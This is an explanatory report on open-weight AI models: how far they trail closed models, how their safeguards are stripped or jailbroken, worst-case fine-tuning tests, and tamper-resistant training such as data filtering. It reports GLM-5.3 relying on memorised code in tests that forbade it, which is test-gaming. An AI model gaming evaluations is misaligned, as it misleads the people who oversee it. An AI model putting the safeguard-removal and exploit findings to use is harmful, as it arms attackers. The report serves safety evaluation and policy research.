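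Closed models also improved in the autumn. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 166 on Epoch's general index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) describe as above the earlier trend. The best open model had been five points behind the leader on 1 September. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also equals Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, it was eight points behind in November, even though it lagged by only two months at release.

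| Open models | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
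| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 2 months at release | Raschka |

The evidence for a narrowing lag comes mainly from AISI's cyber tests, while Epoch's average lag for general ability rose slightly. In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended a trend in the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin warned against relying on this projection because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

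### Public and private tests

A common objection to short estimates of the lag is that developers of open models train them to do well on well-known benchmarks. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months using benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results, including two that were not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one percentage point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA, but 16 points behind on PortBench.

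*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Epoch thinks its own estimate of the lag may be too short because the gap is larger on private benchmarks.

The private tests may also measure different abilities from the public ones. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program, while GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions. An open model might do worse on PortBench because it struggles with long tasks, even if its developer never trained it for particular benchmarks. Comparing scores on public and private versions of the same test would separate the two explanations.

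Developers can also choose which results to publish. Across 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Kimi K3 looked roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on this list, but its ExploitBench result showed a large weakness.

Older comparisons also depend on the choice of tests. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B is counted from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which uses benchmarks from each period, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months.

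Evaluators can also underestimate an open model if they are unfamiliar with it. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. People with the weights can also fine-tune a model for a particular task, which these tests did not attempt.

Closed developers may have private models that are stronger than any they sell, so the published lags probably understate how long an ability stays scarce after a laboratory first develops it. This doesn't matter to a company choosing among available models.

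### Why open models catch up

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. The accusations against Moonshot and MiniMax show that it has become a commercial concern, but there is little public evidence about how much ability it transfers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to questions about this. GLM-5.2 appeared 54 days after GPT-5.5, which would have left time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but probably not to train a large model from scratch.

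The Decoder suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. Developers of closed models try to block requests for exploits, so a company copying their models' answers would get few examples to learn from. A decision by Moonshot to concentrate on other skills would also fit Kimi K3's results.

The evidence for longer post-training is more direct. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, such as showing it worked examples and rewarding it for solving problems. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, Z.ai more than doubled the model's ability to develop exploits in about two months without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Distillation could still have contributed, because the examples used in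 post-training can come from another company's model.

Followers also need less computing power than leaders did. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it calls this figure speculative. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index with about one-eleventh as many training operations. Distillation and methods published by other developers could each explain some of the difference. DeepSeek, for example, described how it taught R1 to reason, and any company could adopt the technique.

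Chinese developers have contributed methods of their own. Moonshot, for example, introduced KDA, a new form of attention (Tunguz, 2026). How much followers rely on distillation, compared with their own post-training and research, matters for policy because limits on distillation would lengthen the lag only if followers could not make up for it with the other two.

### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

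In modeling defender-first release, Commey assumed that sophisticated attackers need 12.6 months on average to find a substitute. If they instead wait for an open model, and that takes 5.5 months on average (the middle of AISI's range), the chance that defenders install their protections in time during a six-month embargo falls from 60% to 48%, with the assumptions about defenders unchanged.

Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to chosen defenders in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch reached a similar conclusion in its own experiment.

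Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A model can therefore be capable of serious harm even when it is several months behind the best closed models.

The lag also depends on which open models people can use. In early December, an American organisation that avoided Chinese models would have been about six months behind with Amazon's Ergo, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag is longer still for people who want to run a model on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

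## Safety tests of released models

Researchers who measure the capability lag usually test models as released. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know what the model could do after someone alters it, and the two results can be very different. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss on long questions about creating biological threats, and the model scored about 0% because it always refused. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology. The copy beat the score of about 20% that the company estimated human experts would get.

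### Why refusals are not enough

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated every model's built-in safeguards, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). CAISI warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the model resists hostile prompts well.

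Many attackers would not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, since others have deliberately removed them from 7,000 open models, according to Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Removing them is also cheap for a capable attacker, and cost about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). A test of how much harm an open model could do in the wrong hands should therefore assume that its safeguards are gone.

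Many published safety scores depend on refusals. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. This helps a company choose a model for its customers, few of whom will retrain it. The index is much less informative about what a criminal could do with the weights, because a criminal could retrain the model to stop refusing.

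*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives each developer a combined score, based partly on how its models answer dangerous requests. Z.ai received 59.3, almost the same as xAI (59.6) and above Google (50.9). Z.ai releases the weights of its GLM models, while Google keeps Gemini on its own servers, so the ranking could change if evaluators first removed every safeguard that a downloader could remove.

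Tests of the unaltered model are more useful for studying accidents, because someone who wants an agent to behave well has no reason to remove its safeguards. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

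Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a near-final copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning, a form of worst-case fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who understood machine learning and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

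The researchers concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained the model to answer questions about laboratory work using a web browser, and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early experiments had shown it trailed experts most. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that are solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text. They also removed its refusals almost completely without reducing its general ability.

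OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The table gives the results for the altered gpt-oss.

| Biology test | What it asks | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
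| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in procedures that experts had used but not put online | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

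Cyber training improved gpt-oss very little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, and no model completed any of the five without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

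Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. It had placed o3 below that level. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, and on most biology tests an existing open model scored about as high as the unaltered gpt-oss did without a browser. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, along with other evidence, such as how attackers might use it.

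### How firm the result was

This reasoning depends on o3 being below the High level. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so o3's rating may have depended heavily on that one test. o3 also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later.

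METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

The comparisons could be wrong in either direction:

- **Other open models.** OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its open competitors. They might have improved with similar training, in which case gpt-oss added less than the results suggest.
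- **o3.** OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get from the closed model by tricking it. If its safeguards actually stop most attackers, gpt-oss gives those people more new help than the comparison implies.
- **Other people's improvements.** Suppose a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss for legitimate research and published the result. A malicious user could then start from a much better model. METR points out that OpenAI's assumptions left this case out.

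Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, and that they used fairly simple tools around the model. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says that much of the danger lies in this surrounding software, which lets a model act on a computer. People can keep improving the software for years after a model's release. Evaluators can retest a closed model with each new tool, and its developer can withdraw it if necessary, but evaluators testing open weights have to anticipate those improvements.

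METR's review made the study more credible, but its scope was narrow. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent ones and partly implemented the sixth, a request for clear criteria.

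### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

A year later, the non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and dangerous uses. It placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark with it.

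Refusals can therefore make a model's ability hard to measure. If SaferAI had counted each of Opus 4.7's refusals as a failure, the model would have looked less capable than GLM-5.2 for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a version of o3 that did not refuse, and CAISI by switching off the closed models' filters.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. SaferAI's result applies to the tasks it chose, and a model may be less likely to refuse a benchmark task that presents an attack as a technical exercise than a plain request to rob someone.

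Even removable refusals can stop opportunists, which is largely why safeguarded open weights rank above minimally restricted ones in Commey's model. A language model that does every dangerous task SaferAI set leaves opportunists very little to overcome, so it may be closer to the minimally restricted kind.

Closed models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As The Next Web points out, the developer of a closed model can fix it once such jailbreaks are found. An estimate of marginal risk should compare the help attackers can get from an open model without safeguards with the help they can get from closed models, which may drop from a lot to a little after a fix.

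### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was dangerous when it announced the model in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find security flaws, and the model became so capable that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

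Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A privately run copy keeps only the training, which fine-tuning can undo.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September, about a month after the weights came out. It used two benchmarks and sessions with its own researchers, all against isolated targets. Vonk gives the main results:

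| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the evaluators made ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 tasks, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could have come from as few as five tasks. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, but it does not show how many kinds of flaw it can exploit.

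GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The test alone is weak evidence, because if GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally capable and tried each task once, GLM-5.3 would get all four successes by chance about 6% of the time. The ExploitBench result makes the conclusion more convincing, especially since Kimi K3 had not achieved code execution on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks in July.

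In another test, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising the model. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and noted that it can also help defenders.

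Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in findings that support its decision to withhold Mythos Preview and its campaign for mandatory testing. It also chose the techniques used against both companies' safeguards, and it knows more about protecting Claude than about protecting GLM.

Anthropic is not the only source for the finding about ability, however. Z.ai had warned about the same skills, and CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three. The lack of refusals supports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but it does not confirm the exact percentages or the comparison with Claude.

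Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview also makes GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because Mythos Preview was five months old and newer closed models were much better at exploits. The comparison is useful for judging how long Anthropic's restraint kept this ability scarce, but not for judging how GLM-5.3 compared with the best models available in September.

### A baseline that rises with every release

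The case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on how little it added to existing open models, but small additions can accumulate over successive releases, and measurement error can make them hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's results had error margins of several points, so a developer could honestly report that a three-point gain on a 100-point test was indistinguishable from zero. Ten successive releases with gains of that size could raise the best open score by 30 points.

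A small gain on a test can also make a large difference to an attack with many steps. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time:

0.90²⁰ = 0.12

If the model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole attack triples to 36%. A developer that measured only single steps would see just the gain of five percentage points.

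The baseline for measuring marginal risk can rise a long way, as it has with GLM-5.3. In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tried could complete its simulated networks without hints. A developer that compares a new model with GLM-5.3 today could report almost no marginal cyber risk even if the new model builds working browser exploits.

Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release raises it much.

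One answer is to set a fixed limit on dangerous ability and test every model against it, regardless of which models are already public. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. The threshold would have to be public, unlike OpenAI's for biology, so that people outside the company could tell whether a model had crossed it. Developers could also compare every model with the open models available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, to show the total increase in dangerous ability since then.

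Fixed limits have a serious weakness, however. If one developer ignores the limit and publishes a dangerous model, withholding equally capable models does little for safety. Marginal risk is still the right measure of what a single company's decision will change. A government or a group of developers can influence the whole series of releases, so the accumulated risk matters more to them.

A model that scores no higher than existing ones may still add risk. Wallace and colleagues note that models also differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them. For example, many people who could not run GLM-5.3 could run a model that matched it but worked on a laptop.

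### How rarely developers test for this

Few developers appear to test open models in a way that accounts for these risks. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing methods were designed for closed models. They propose four approaches for open models, which they call proportional evaluation. They also reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all four criteria and most met none.

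The review came from the research organisation RAND, whose researchers proposed the four criteria themselves, so a low score does not mean a developer broke an accepted standard. Developers may also have run some tests without publishing them. But a worst-case test that nobody outside the company knows about cannot reassure the public, and one family out of 37 is a very poor record.

thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, made a similar complaint when gpt-oss came out, writing that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly consider what malicious fine-tuning could do to their open models. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

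Cost probably explains part of this. OpenAI used its best internal training methods and had access to biology experts and private test questions. A university or small start-up could not repeat that work, and it would not be worth doing for a weak model. A company publishing a model near the frontier has less of an excuse, because it already has the equipment and staff to train one.

Outsiders can do some of this testing once the weights are public. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, describes tests that the company ran on its own copy of the model. Outsiders cannot examine a closed model so freely, which is an advantage of open weights. But tests done after the weights are public come too late to influence the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights appeared, Anthropic about a month after, and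 Irregular's results became public after two months. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, so Moonshot could have acted on their findings.

### From test scores to harm

A model can do well on a dangerous-ability test for reasons that would not help an attacker. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on code it remembered from training, so it could compare the altered program with the original. An attacker looking for a new flaw in real software has no clean original to compare it with, so the test overstated the model's ability to find new flaws.

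Pogorelec adds that the model kept reproducing remembered code in separate tests that explicitly prohibited it. Scores on known flaws, including Z.ai's reported CyberGym result, could also partly reflect memory. Anthropic's browser test is stronger evidence because GLM-5.3 could not simply have remembered flaws that were previously unknown.

Simulated networks without active defenders, such as The Last Ones, can also make attacks look easier than they are. Outside a test, an attacker has to get the model running, choose a victim and profit from the attack. Tests can miss abilities too, because evaluators may spend only a few days on a model that attackers will work with for months.

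Tests measure harm less directly in biology. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions as proxies for difficult stages of real work. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to teach a beginner to hold the equipment properly. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain, not on a trial in which beginners tried to follow the advice. They also call for better benchmarks based on the tasks a user would have to complete.

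OpenAI's definition of High risk in biology depends on whether novices can do more with the model than without it. But its study of gpt-oss measured the model's answers, as SaferAI did with GLM-5.2. To measure directly how much a model helps novices, researchers could randomly assign them to two groups and give both the same harmless laboratory tasks. One group would have the internet and older models, and the other would also have the new model with its refusals removed.

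The early comparisons by RAND and OpenAI, which found no significant advantage over the internet alone, tested the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024. A trial would also have to be large to detect a difference between low success rates. If 5% of beginners completed the work without the model and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial with 50 people in each group would probably find no significant effect.

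## Safeguards trained into the weights

Suppose a trial showed that a new model helped beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Its developer could publish the weights more safely if they contained a safeguard that was hard to remove. People can easily remove refusals, so researchers have instead tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or training the model so that harmful abilities are hard to restore.

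Neither offers permanent protection. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them take more work to remove. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning its safeguards can withstand. Researchers usually measure it in tokens of further training or in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

### Suppressing what a model has learned

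Most attempts at tamper resistance start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Unlearning retrains the model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, so that the model learns to withstand it.

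These defences have held up poorly. Casper and colleagues report that when people other than the inventors test them, even the best last only several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist tampering. All five lost their safeguards while keeping at least 90% of their score on a test of general ability.

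A likely reason, according to Tse and colleagues, is that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, so an attacker only has to recover it.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that had never read the dangerous material would be harder to corrupt. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon, using a filter with two stages:

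1. **A list of terms.** A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. This discarded a good deal of harmless biology but made dangerous text less likely to remain in the training data.

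The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on harmless facts related to biological threats. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

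Circuit breaking suppressed this knowledge about as well at first. The two methods differed once the researchers altered the models or added information to the prompt:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Protection unchanged | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about biological threats | Substantial protection after 10,000 steps | Protection failed more than ten times sooner |
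| Answer included in the prompt | No protection | Protection held |
| Fine-tuning and answer in the prompt together | No protection | No protection |

The Wikipedia result matters for downstream innovation because a company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' exam scores.

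### How much protection this gives

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much, and that an attacker who could run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They think finding suitable text is the greater obstacle. The WMDP exams and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

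That would stop most opportunists but probably not a government. But only one group would need to do the work and publish the result, as with models stripped of their refusals.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper supports a weaker claim. It reports that the model resisted a limited set of attacks and warns that other attacks would probably work better.

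The filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt may be a more serious problem. On 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, they answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker could run the same search without the model, so the model would add little.

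This is persuasive when the answer is in one paper, but less so when someone has to combine dozens of papers and decide which to trust, because a capable model might help with that even if it had not been trained on the subject. Human novices are worse than experts at searching for technical answers, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

### Follow-ups in 2026

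The models in the experiment were weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models they tested. No follow-up published in 2026 appears to have compared filtered and unfiltered language models larger than 6.9 billion weights. Casper and colleagues mention that a form of filtering proved ineffective for a larger model, gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much data they filter, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed because of the model's size or how OpenAI applied it.

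Studies of smaller models suggest that filtering becomes more effective with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Such models are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth as much computation. When they removed only the medical tokens within documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much. The model became slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects.

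Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They also tested an alternative to filtering, in which a model stores most of its knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate module. The developer can delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines dangerous knowledge to chosen weights and then sets those weights to zero.

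Labelling mistakes may also do less harm with modules than with filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, filtering left the model with as much sensitive knowledge as an ordinary model gains from 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. But their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

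Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of those documents. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, they measured how much medical text it took to undo each form of protection:

| Protection | Tokens needed to undo it |
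|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the protection about 20 times as much work to undo, but the 2.09 million tokens required are still only 0.01% of the model's training data. Filtering also looks much weaker here than in "Deep Ignorance", where it withstood 305 million tokens, but the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted the protection as undone once the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles well before it learns enough facts to pass an exam, so the two token counts are not comparable.

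Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

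### Where developers lack tools

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer and group them by stage of development and release. They also read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, to see which safeguards the developers mentioned.

| Stage | What is missing | Families whose documentation mentions it |
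|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Evidence of which harms filtering prevents, and accurate filters for many languages and larger models | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Methods that outsiders cannot quickly undo, and lasting protection when harmful information is in the prompt | 0 of 10 |
| Testing altered models | Agreement on which alterations to test, and ways to test thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
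| Releasing in stages | Practical ways to give people partial access before full release | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing released models | Watermarks that survive ordinary changes, and ways to trace a model's ancestry on a large scale | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so these counts are a better measure of what developers disclose than of what they do. The first row's count of six overstates even how many disclosed filtering, because some of those developers described choosing safer examples for later training instead.

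The gap in staged release matters especially because published weights can't be recalled. A developer could put part of a model on users' machines and keep the rest on its own servers while watching for problems. But attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encryption can also let people use a model without seeing its weights, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

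Outsiders also have no practical way to verify that a developer filtered its data. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that training left out certain documents, but producing one for a large model would take far too much computation. A government that required filtering would have to inspect the data or test the finished model.

### What success would change in biology

If filtering worked on frontier models, a developer could publish a model that contained little information about biological weapons but was still about as useful to programmers, lawyers and most scientists. This would weaken Amodei's main argument against some open releases.

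The loss would mainly affect people who study viruses or develop vaccines. They could supply the relevant papers in the prompt, though people trying to misuse the model could do the same. Researchers could also apply to use a complete version on the developer's servers.

Filtering cannot protect models that are already public. Attackers could keep using an older, unfiltered model, so the benefit would come only as filtered models became much more capable than unfiltered ones. A single leading developer that did not filter could remove most of that benefit.

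Filtering also would not prevent every kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it fails to prevent abusive text because writing such text requires no precise knowledge.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* objects that governments could also use these methods for censorship. The paper notes that only well-resourced organisations can filter the data and retrain a model from scratch. At present, someone with the weights can add missing historical or political facts through fine-tuning, but stronger tamper resistance could make that harder too.

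### Why cybersecurity is harder

Attackers and defenders need to find the same flaws, and both need to understand how software works. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, observes that strong coding models may automate attack and defence. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested that hacking ability may be a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). If so, removing that ability would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers.

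Developers can still leave the most specialised material out of the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on attacks. This may deprive a model of ready-made methods, but a model that understands software well could work out some of them itself.

Roland and colleagues reduced their models' knowledge of cybersecurity, but the text they set apart consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the models could predict similar papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be good at finding flaws in code.

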